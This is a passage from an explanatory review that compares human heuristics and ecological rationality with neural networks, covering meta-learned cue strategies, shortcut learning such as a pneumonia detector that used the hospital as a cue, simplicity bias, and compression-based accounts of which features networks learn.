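Binz and colleagues tested their predictions on students at the University of Marburg, who judged which of two aliens would win a sports contest. Each student completed 30 tasks of ten comparisons, with new cue weights in every task and feedback after every choice. The researchers told one group that the cues were ordered from most to least predictive, and another that higher values were always better.

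| Information given | Cues | Participants | Correct choices | Best account of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4 | 28 | 68% | One cue, for 23 participants |
| Directions | 4 | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting, for all 24 |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 72% | Meta-learned network, for 22 |
| Neither | 4 | 23 | 57% | Meta-learned network, for 9 |

The first two rows leave out the meta-learned network because its predictions overlap with those of the heuristics. When the researchers included it, with β fitted to the data, it explained the pooled choices better than any competing model in all three main experiments. It could account for the students in the ranking group who used more than one cue, and for the directions group's good choices before any feedback. Students with a higher fitted β, meaning a simpler strategy, also answered faster. Earlier, *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and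 Endres, 2019) found that variation within a family of such networks resembled differences between people who chose repeatedly between two uncertain payoffs.

These results are notable because every cue was free and in plain view, and in most earlier studies of that kind, weighted sums described people better than take-the-best did. The evidence is weaker for the environment with neither ranking nor directions. The researchers first ran that experiment with four cues, but only 14 of the 23 students did better than chance, so they repeated it with two cues.

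The "ideal observer", one of the rival models, was also at a disadvantage because it did not use the ranking or the directions. The students got this information from instructions, whereas the networks learned it from millions of practice tasks. The students did not improve from one task to the next, so they probably had their strategies before the experiments. The experiments support the predicted match between rules and environments, but they cannot show that people acquired the rules as the networks did.

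### Practice tasks from a language model

Binz and colleagues invented their environments, so it is unclear whether everyday problems would produce the same strategies. Real datasets are too few for meta-learning, so *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 2, a language model from 2023, to generate the tasks. Claude 2 proposed cues and categories, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein, and then supplied numerical examples. The researchers generated tasks with three different numbers of cues, about 10,000 for each, and used them to train a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to learn new categories from examples. The resulting model, called ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI), has no complexity penalty.

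The generated tasks resembled 28 real classification datasets. A simple statistical model reached about 75 percent accuracy on both, compared with almost 100 percent on artificial tasks. In both, the cues were often correlated, and a few cues accounted for much of the predictive power.

ERMI was then tested on classic psychology experiments. In one, people sort eight figures that vary in shape, size and color according to one of six hidden rules. Under the rule that depends on a combination of two features, people made errors on 6 percent of trials, ERMI on 9 percent, and a network trained on artificial linear tasks on 41 percent.

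ERMI also explained individual choices better than seven rival models in two datasets, though narrowly. It was the best model for an estimated 43 percent of people in one dataset, compared with 41 percent for the runner-up, and for 32 percent in the other, compared with 24 percent. But it learned much faster than people. In a third experiment, it generalized in a human-like way after two blocks of practice, while people needed 16 or more. Jagadish and colleagues suggest that limiting the model's computational resources could close part of this gap.

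Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, extended the method to 15 experiments, including the paired comparisons with aliens. They asked Claude 2 for tasks with ranked cues, positive cues or neither restriction, and trained a separate network on each set. After ten comparisons, the average Gini coefficient was 0.34 for ranked cues, 0.07 for positive cues and 0.18 for neither restriction. They interpret these values as one-reason decisions, equal weighting and a weighted combination, respectively. This would mean that heuristics can emerge without a capacity limit.

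The order of the three numbers fits this reading, but the first is too low for one-reason decisions. A single-cue rule would score 0.75, while sets of four weights drawn at random from a normal distribution score about 0.3 on average. The training tasks help explain the low figure. The first cue was the most important in only 52 percent of the "ranked" tasks, compared with 44 percent of the unrestricted ones, so a network that always relied on it would often have used the wrong cue. The result looks like the mild tendency that Binz and colleagues found at a β of zero.

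ERMI predicted people's choices well. It was the best model for an estimated 73 percent of people in the two-cue experiment without ranking or directions, and for 63 percent in the four-cue version. But the models it was compared with did not include a network with a complexity penalty, so the comparison cannot show that a capacity limit is unnecessary. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that ERMI largely leaves out cognitive constraints, but add that the training data may already contain them because the data ultimately come from people with limited minds.

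### From small networks to deployed systems

Large language models, like these small networks, can learn a new task from examples in their input while their connection weights stay fixed. This makes it plausible that they also acquire rules that suit the tasks they trained on.

The capacity limit is harder to apply to large models. Binz and colleagues explicitly penalized description length, and their one-cue strategy depended on that penalty, whereas developers train large models mainly to predict text or earn reward. A large model has many more connections than a recurrent network with 128 units, but it must also handle many more tasks, so its size alone does not show whether capacity is scarce for any one of them. Gradient descent's bias toward simple functions might partly substitute for the penalty.

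The small networks were also unusually easy to interpret because they were designed to produce a weight for each cue. Finding out which information a language model ignores requires other methods, including study of its internal mechanisms. One also cannot infer a model's strategy from its knowledge of the world. Claude 2, for example, could generate tasks with realistic statistics, but when the researchers had it learn categories itself, its behavior matched people's less closely than that of the small network trained on those tasks.

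Binz and colleagues also trained a separate network for each environment, so they did not test whether one network could work out which environment it was in and choose a rule accordingly, as a deployed system must. Nor did they test what happens to a learned heuristic after the regularity behind it disappears. If the cues were shuffled, the network trained on ranked cues would probably keep relying on whichever cue came first. It might not recover with feedback, because the penalty would have removed the connections it needed to learn that another cue mattered more.

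## Are the shortcuts of deep networks ecologically rational?

The small networks described above learned regularities that researchers had built into the training tasks. Ordinary training data also contain regularities that nobody planned, and networks exploit those too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites a network that recognizes cows in meadows but not on beaches, because it relies on the grass. The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training distribution but not in the wider range of cases the network's designers had in mind.

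### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues explain the idea with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The possible decision rules form nested sets:

- All rules, including useless ones. An example is to answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, although both shapes are white.
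- Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these are overfitted and fail on any new picture.
- Rules that also work on new pictures from the same distribution. One can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
- Rules that also work on pictures from outside that distribution, in the way the designers intend. Here only shape qualifies.

A shortcut belongs to the third set but not the fourth. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network on this task, it learned to rely on location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes appeared in other places. Nothing in the training pictures favors shape over location. The architecture also matters. A convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture, so it could not have taken this shortcut.

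The contests between take-the-best and regression tested only whether each strategy belonged to the third set, so on that evidence alone, take-the-best could itself be a shortcut. The state-capital cue is a shortcut for anyone who wants to compare cities in general, because it fails in the United States.

### The pneumonia detector

The best-documented medical case is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), and kept X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals for an outside test. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent at Indiana. Most Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the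 radiology department, and the labels there also counted cases that a radiologist had described only as possible pneumonia.

The scores below give the chance that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained at Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
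| Network trained at NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Network trained at both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Hospital alone, ignoring the X-ray | 0.861 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network trained at both hospitals scored very well on the pooled patients. Within either hospital, it did about as well as the network trained there alone, so its high pooled score came largely from telling the hospitals apart.

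This score measures success at paired comparisons like those in the German cities task, so we can calculate the validity of the hospital as a cue. When a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it come from different hospitals, the sick patient is the one from Mount Sinai about 98 percent of the time, given the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. The cue distinguishes the patients in roughly three quarters of all pairs of a sick and a well patient in the pooled data, but in none of the pairs from a single hospital.

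A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from both hospitals. It used the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but it could also identify the hospital without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common in the wards. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

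The pneumonia detector trained at both Mount Sinai and NIH had learned something about lungs as well as how to tell the two hospitals apart. It also had the highest score of the three networks in Indiana, where telling them apart could not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the detector made its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

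Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence that the detector used the hospital as a cue by varying how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With rates of 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. With the rates reversed, it scored 0.849 and 0.683. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are imprecise, but they show no sign that the large gains at the two hospitals carried over.

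### The rats and the paint

Animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle shades of color on the walls. This was surprising because a rat's retina supports only crude color vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odor.

The story rests on a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how often it occurs. Odor was an excellent cue in that maze, and the rats lost nothing by using it. The experimenters mistakenly took success in the maze as proof of color vision. Geirhos and colleagues accept that what counts as the intended solution depends on the observer, and they warn against crediting a network with a high-level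 ability when a shortcut would explain its score.

### Predictivity and availability

The vocabularies of the two fields match closely, with one exception:

| Heuristics | Shortcut learning |
|---|---|
| Cue | Feature |
| Cue validity | Predictivity |
| No exact counterpart | Availability |
| Environment in which people learn the cues | Training distribution |
| Test on a random half of the same dataset | Test on new data from the same distribution |
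| Use of the rule in another country | Test under distribution shift |

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, define the predictivity of a feature z as the probability that its sign matches the label y:

ρ = P(y = sign(z)).

The features in their experiments always make a prediction, so predictivity and cue validity coincide.

Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. Take-the-best has no equivalent, because it ranks cues by validity alone. Looking up cues takes people effort, so they might be tempted to check an easy one first. But a network receives all its input at once, so availability affects which features it learns to use, not how much effort it takes to consult them later. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, report simulations in which take-the-best stayed accurate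 when its cue order only roughly matched the cues' validities, so a slightly wrong order need not do much harm.

To test how networks weigh a feature's predictivity against its availability, Hermann and colleagues generated data with two features. The "core" feature agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, and the "shortcut" feature did so no more often. They embedded both in a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution. Because the features are correlated, even the best possible classifier may use the shortcut to some extent. They therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did, and called this shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

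When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Networks without nonlinear steps showed relatively little bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce the bias.

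A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives the exchange rate. Let a be the amplification of a feature, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations, which rises with predictivity. The network leans toward the more available feature when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where feature 1 is the more available one. For a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90, μ is 1.28, and for a shortcut with 0.85 it is 1.04. The shortcut therefore needs only 1.24 times the amplification of the core feature. A much poorer shortcut, with a predictivity of 0.60, would need about five times as much. The result gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the proof depends on several approximations, so it supports the experiments without showing that every nonlinear network must be badly biased.

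The same pattern appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too heavily, even if the square was more predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, in which the bird matched the label 99 percent of the time. As they made the background more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these birds improved when the researchers removed patches of the background or took away its color.

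A network can therefore rank its cues differently from take-the-best, even when it has enough data to learn which cue is better. This weakens the claim that shortcuts are ecologically rational, because a rule that relies on the background more than its predictivity justifies does not fully fit even its training environment. The pneumonia detector is different, because the hospital was an extremely good cue in the pooled data.

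### How a shortcut gets ahead in training

Hermann and colleagues describe which feature a network comes to rely on, but not how this happens over the course of training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) offer an account in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. In their example, a network must separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each digit is red or green, and its color matches the right answer 90 percent of the time. Its shape always determines the answer, yet the network learns color first. One reason is that color accounts for 25 percent of the variation among the pictures, while the difference between the two groups of digits accounts for 17 percent.

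Each training example pulls the network's weights in some direction. Li and colleagues treat the examples as players in a game with two strategies, pulling toward the digit or pulling toward the color. An example's payoff is the drop in its own error after an update, and strategies with higher payoffs spread, as they do in biologists' models of evolving populations. Suppose that the network has learned a fair amount about color and almost nothing about digits. Setting these amounts at 0.4 and 0.02, and the interference between the two strategies at 0.5, their formulas give the following payoffs:

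| | Update favors digit | Update favors color |
|---|---|---|
| Example pulls toward digit | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Example pulls toward color | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Every example would do best if all of them pulled toward the digit. But with these numbers, pulling toward the digit is better for an example than pulling toward color only when more than 57 percent of the examples do it, so color's early lead can sustain itself.

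Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the color strategy takes over in the long run if every update uses all the examples, but the digit strategy takes over if each update uses a small random batch. By chance, some batches contain mostly examples that pull toward the digit, and these get the high payoff. Random noise in the pictures has the opposite effect. A network that relies on color can reduce its remaining errors by memorizing the noise in individual pictures, so training pushes it less toward learning the digits.

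The comparison with heuristics must also account for the order of learning. Take-the-best scores each cue separately by its right and wrong answers, so a poor cue gains no advantage from being learned first. In a network, however, the benefit of learning a feature depends on what the network has already learned, and two equally good rules may have very different chances of being learned.

The proofs assume that separate parts of the network handle color and digits, and that the examples' pulls keep a fixed relation to these parts. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their random groups only approximate real batches. In their experiment with a small network, training in batches of 128 raised accuracy on new pictures modestly, from 97.1 to 98.1 percent. Random batches may reduce shortcuts, but they do not prevent them. They are standard practice, and the pneumonia networks still learned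 to use the hospital as a shortcut when trained by a method of this kind.

### Rational in which environment?

The two main examples get different results on the three tests from the first section. The star-and-moon network passes all three. It ignores shape, it fits an environment in which each shape has fixed locations, and its success disappears when the locations change. The pneumonia detector passes the second and third tests, because its advantage grew and shrank with the difference between the hospitals. It does not clearly pass the first, because it used the hospital in addition to the lungs rather than ignoring relevant information. It would probably have transferred better if it had ignored the hospital. A shortcut is therefore not always a heuristic, since some shortcuts add a cue that the designers would have left out.

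A more basic objection to calling either rule ecologically rational is that success on a dataset is not practical success. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* describes ecological rationality as the study of how people achieve practical success, and a dataset matters only as a stand-in for something else. Telling Mount Sinai's X-rays from NIH's has no practical use in itself. Even in the two training hospitals, the detector's pooled score overstated its usefulness to a doctor, because a doctor compares patients within one hospital, where the cue is useless.

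Defenders can reply that calling a heuristic ecologically rational never meant that it was good in general. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer write that a heuristic is "neither good nor bad per se", since its merit depends on the environment. On this view, the detector is ecologically rational for ranking the pooled patients but not for ranking patients in Indiana.

The reply is correct by definition, but it means the label offers no reassurance. If a rule can be ecologically rational for any collection of data on which it does well, then we can't infer from the label how a trained policy will behave elsewhere. The useful part of the claim is the description of the environment. A buyer in Indiana would have reason for caution if told that the detector works where one hospital has far more pneumonia than the other, rather than just that it is ecologically rational.

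Describing the environment can be difficult, though. In *Cognitive success*, Schurz (2014) presents a dilemma for ecological rationality. A locally adapted rule needs the right environment, but people often face changing environments, and the available guidance on which rule to select often requires information they lack. For example, a rule may be worth using if its validity exceeds 0.5, but people may learn its validity only afterwards. Schurz also reports exceptions to both parts of the common guideline that take-the-best suits overlapping cues and weighted sums suit independent ones.

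Testing a network at other hospitals is not always enough either. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network might learn to detect the tube, and this rule could work at every hospital that treats the condition the same way. But it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis.

### Ecological traps

Biologists have studied the same kind of failure in animals, whose rules of thumb Hutchinson and Gigerenzer regard as closely related to human heuristics. An animal usually cannot measure in advance how many offspring it will raise at a site. As *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains, migratory birds have little time to choose a breeding site, so they rely on indirect cues such as vegetation. These cues have to predict a site's quality later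 in the season as well as on the day the bird chooses it.

An ecological trap arises when the environment changes so fast that a once-reliable cue leads animals to prefer a worse habitat. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* gives the example of aquatic insects that are attracted to polarized light. Some roads and buildings reflect it more strongly than streams do, so the insects lay their eggs there, where the eggs die, and often do worse than if they had chosen a site at random.

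The insects' rule still detects polarized light, just as the pneumonia detector could still pick up features of an X-ray that depend on the machine, but the relation between the cue and what it stood for has changed. Some rules depend on relations that are much harder to break. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe an ant that measures a possible nest by laying a scent trail inside and then counting how often it crosses the trail on a second visit. It crosses the trail more often in a smaller cavity, for geometric reasons that hold in any crack in a rock. This rule is as simple as the polarized-light rule but much less exposed to changes in the landscape.

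Some ecological traps do more harm than others. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) modeled connected animal populations and found the worst effects where traps made up a large share of the habitats, were highly attractive and sharply reduced survival or reproduction. The corresponding factors for a network are how often it will meet cases where its cue fails, how heavily it relies on that cue, and how much harm each error does. Shortcut bias measures only how heavily the network relies on the cue.

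Whether animals escape a trap depends on how they acquired the preference. *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that traps are most stable when the preference is directly genetic. They are less stable when animals come to prefer the habitat they experienced themselves, because a few will end up in the better habitat by accident and their offspring will then choose it. Animals that choose a habitat by how well they perform in it should not be trapped unless they misjudge their performance. But learning may come too late. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps give an animal only one chance in its life to respond.

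A deployed network whose weights no longer change is closest to the genetic case. It will keep using the hospital or the background as a cue until someone retrains it, and retraining helps only if the new data include cases in which the cue predicts the wrong answer.

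## Does gradient descent's preference for simple functions help in the way heuristics do?

Networks often learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule because the shortcut is easier to learn. The same tendency to learn easy rules helps explain why neural networks work at all. A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data, and most of them would fail on new cases. Trained networks nevertheless tend to learn the simpler ones, which often succeed. This tendency, called simplicity bias, acts like a strong prior, as tallying and take-the-best do, so it lowers variance but can introduce bias. Whether it helps depends on whether the right function is simple.

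### Slow waves before fast ones

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. For example, a network trained to fit a year of daily temperatures will usually learn the seasonal rise and fall before the day-to-day jumps.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a curve made by adding ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles over the interval and the fastest with 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest, so that leaving it out caused much more error. Random changes to the weights of a trained network disrupted the fast waves most. Producing a fast wave requires precise coordination among many weights, so relatively few settings of the weights produce one.

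This order of learning can filter out noise. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two handwritten digits after adding a wave of noise to the target values. When the noise varied rapidly, the network learned the true labels first, so its error on clean labels fell early in training and then rose as it began to fit the noise. Slowly varying noise did more harm, because the network learned it as readily as the labels. Spectral bias thus protects a learner in environments where the noise varies faster than the signal.

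*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same bias in image classifiers trained on standard photo collections. On one of the collections, though, changes to training that improved accuracy tended to produce functions that varied faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class.

### An Occam's razor before training starts

A more general measure of simplicity is the length of a function's shortest description. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, applied this measure to functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function amounts to a list of 128 answers. The rule "answer yes if the first input is yes" gives a block of 64 noes and a block of 64 yeses, which can be described in a few words. Most lists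 have no description much shorter than the list itself.

The researchers trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions (2⁶⁴) fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple.

To find out why, Mingard and colleagues set the weights at random, without any training, and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a function f fell steeply with its description length K(f), roughly as

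P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)).

The number of functions with description length K grows as about 2^K, which cancels the fall of about 2^(−K) in the probability of each one. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, although there are vastly more complex ones. With a slightly weaker bias, where the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of 120 bits would together be about a million times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

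The researchers weakened the bias in certain networks by starting them from larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function in these networks, but this was not enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. The altered networks did much worse than the original ones on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex targets. The pattern was similar for handwritten digits and small photographs. Since the researchers varied the strength of the bias directly, this is good evidence that the bias itself helps networks generalize.

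The experiment also shows that much of the bias attributed to gradient descent is present before training, because it comes from the network's architecture and initial weights. Gradient descent then finds each function with roughly the same probability as sampling random networks and keeping those that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that training adds biases of its own.

They also point out that no bias helps everywhere, because every learner predicts unseen cases equally badly on average across all possible target functions. A preference for simplicity helps because the tasks people give to networks have a lot of simple structure. This is Simon's scissors argument, with the network's bias as one blade and the structure of the data as the other.

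### The wrong simple feature

A simple function that fits the data can still be the wrong one. Suppose a network has to tell white swans from bears. Color is the simple feature and works for every animal except polar bears. Classifying by shape requires a more complicated boundary between the classes but produces almost no mistakes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used this example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, an early argument against this bias.

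A feature's complexity here is the number of straight pieces in the boundary it needs. In one dataset, one number could separate the classes perfectly with a single cut, while each of 49 others needed several cuts to do so. The trained networks used the simple number alone. Shuffling the other 49 among the examples hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the simple number reduced accuracy to chance.

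The result also held for pictures that combined a handwritten 0 with a car, or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one reached 95.4 percent accuracy when given only the vehicles.

In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95 percent accuracy, while every complex feature could give 100 percent. The networks still relied on the simple one and got about 95 percent of new cases right. They had enough data to do better, since the same kinds of network reached 100 percent once the researchers removed the simple feature. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98 and 100 percent, so they had probably memorized most of the cases that the simple feature could not classify reliably, leaving little error to make them learn the better features.

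A network like this bases each decision on one feature, as take-the-best does, but take-the-best would have started with a cue that was right every time. Ignoring the other features lowered accuracy by five percentage points, so this is not a less-is-more effect. Like take-the-best, the network also gives no sign that conditions have changed after a distribution shift, because it remains just as confident when every complex feature contradicts the simple one.

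Shah and colleagues designed their datasets so that some features were much more complex than others, and they only conjecture that the result extends beyond such data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such artificial data because they had no general and rigorous definition of a feature.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a trivial rule seems to solve a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades, the rule is probably a shortcut. The paper suggests training a small network on the same data. That network can learn only simple rules, so if it does well, the data probably contain such a rule.

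### Paying for a rule in bits

The amount of training data may determine whether simplicity bias leads toward a shortcut or away from one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression. Suppose two people have the same N pictures, but only one knows the labels and has to send them to the other. The sender can first send a rule that predicts the labels, then whatever is needed to correct its predictions. If the rule gives the true label a probability p, specifying that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. A more accurate rule shortens the corrections but may take more bits to describe.

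The best choice is the rule that minimizes

L(rule) + N · D(rule),

where L is the length of the rule in bits and D is the excess cost per example, meaning the average number of bits it needs beyond those needed by the best possible predictor. Marty and colleagues propose that trained networks choose among features approximately as this formula predicts.

The following comparison of three rules uses invented complexity values. The shortcut uses a superficial feature. The robust rule uses only features that mean the same thing in every environment. The third rule also identifies which environment an example comes from, as the pneumonia detector did when it used the hospital as a cue.

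| | Length in bits | Excess bits per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | **400** | 3,100 | 300,100 |
| Robust rule | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | **1,500** | 51,000 |
| Rule that identifies the environment | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,010 | 10,100 | **20,000** |

The robust rule is 900 bits longer than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per example, so it uses fewer bits in total after 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The rule that identifies the environment is 9,000 bits longer than the robust rule and saves a further 0.04 bits per example, so it uses the fewest bits after 9,000/0.04 = 225,000 examples. A learner therefore selects the robust rule only between 3,600 and 225,000 examples.

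Below this range, more data make the learner more robust. Above it, the learner uses a rule that predicts better in its training environments but may fail in a new one, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. If the robust rule took more than about 8,600 bits to describe, the range would disappear, and the learner would go straight from the shortcut to the rule that identifies the environment.

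Dividing the total by N gives D + L/N, an error plus a complexity penalty. Binz and colleagues' small networks were trained to minimize a sum of the same form, with a fixed constant β in place of 1/N. Ordinary training adds no such penalty, so the claim is only that networks behave roughly as if it were there. The comparison suggests that simplicity bias can replace an explicit capacity limit while data are scarce, but that its influence fades as data accumulate.

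The account may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the 95 percent feature. A sample large enough to learn a complex rule may still be too small for the rule's added accuracy to outweigh its length.

### Color, shape and watermark

Marty and colleagues tested the account on the task from Li and colleagues' example, sorting red and green digits into 0–4 and 5–9, but drew the digits from two environments in which the colors had opposite meanings. In one version, three quarters of the digits came from the same environment, so a network that always read color the same way would be right 75 percent of the time, while shape always gave the right answer. Networks trained on few examples relied on color, and those trained on more relied on shape.

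In the other version, the two environments were equally common, so color was useless to a network that could not tell them apart. The researchers also flipped 15 percent of the labels, so a network that used only shape could reach at most 85 percent accuracy. They then added a watermark along one edge of each picture, a column of 32 black or white pixels in one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could tell which environment a picture came from, interpret the color correctly and predict every label. As the theory predicts, networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark when they had more.

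The researchers predicted where the switches would occur. To estimate the length of a rule, they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra error the networks made before they had seen enough examples to learn the rule. They then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Noisier colors made networks switch to shape earlier, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. Across all versions, the correlation between predicted and observed switches was 0.976.

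This is strong support, although the prediction is less independent than it looks. A rule counts as short if a network learns it from few examples, so simplicity was measured with the same kind of network whose choices it was used to predict. Measurements taken for each feature separately predicted which feature the network used when the features appeared together.

Marty and colleagues describe several limits of their work. Their theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, some of them perfectly predictive, whereas most real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact. The theory also predicts abrupt switches, but the networks shifted gradually, using a mixture of features in between. Estimating a rule's length requires training many networks from scratch, so the researchers used only small networks and simple pictures. No one knows whether a large deployed model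 has a robust range or, if it does, where that range lies.

They suggest two ways to keep a learner within the range. Training on more varied environments makes the shortcut less predictive, so the learner abandons it sooner. If greater variety raised the shortcut's excess loss in the example above from 0.30 to 0.55 bits, the learner would switch to the robust rule at 1,800 examples instead of 3,600. Limiting the amount of data could keep the learner from reaching the upper switch, but developers would have to know where that switch is. Pretraining makes it harder to locate, because a model that has already learned from broad data needs fewer further examples to learn a complex rule. This could apply to the rule that identifies the environment as well as to the robust one.

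### When noise favors the wrong rule

Noise in the inputs can make a simple rule the best one for the training data even when it is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is yes only if two bits are both 1, and each bit in the training data has a 30 percent chance of being flipped. If a training example shows two 1s, the chance that both bits were really 1 is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. Always answering no is therefore the most accurate rule for the noisy data, even though it gets a quarter of the cases wrong when the data is clean.

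*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network with less simplicity bias, on problems of this kind. The networks were trained on strings of bits with random flips, then tested on clean strings. On one task, finding the majority value among a few relevant bits, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers were also more likely to learn parity, which is whether the number of 1s among the relevant bits is odd or even.

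These tasks are special because the correct function is also the best one for the noisy data, provided that the majority is taken over an odd number of bits. For most functions, the two differ. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random functions of a few bits and found that transformers usually failed to learn them, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. Simplicity bias may not be the cause, since any learner that minimizes error on the noisy data will tend toward the wrong function.

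To isolate the bias, the researchers built a task in which the correct function and a much simpler one were about equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers learned the simpler function. When the researchers changed the training objective to favor functions whose output changes more easily when an input bit flips, some transformers learned the correct function, but only when this incentive was within a narrow range of strengths. The LSTMs also failed to learn the correct function, because they overfitted, so reducing simplicity bias is not enough by itself. The experiments used independent bit flips and fairly high noise rates, which may be uncommon in natural data.

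Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with plain multilayer networks on parity tasks. Transformers did better when labels were often wrong, but worse on parities over many bits. In one test, five weak cues were right 60 percent of the time, and a sixth, more complex cue was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fit the training data almost perfectly but had difficulty using the sixth cue when it involved 10 or more bits. Sampling new examples at every step helped the plain networks but often made the transformers worse.

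The title refers to a result that resembles a less-is-more effect but has a different cause. After 10,000 training steps on an 18-bit parity task, a transformer scored 76 percent on new cases when trained on 8,000 examples, but only 50 percent when trained on 80,000. The second network had not learned its training examples either, and it reached 100 percent when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data. More varied data had slowed learning, whereas regression lost to take-the-best because it overfitted. The transformers were much larger than the plain networks and used different training settings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of architecture.

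### Different optimizers learn features in a different order

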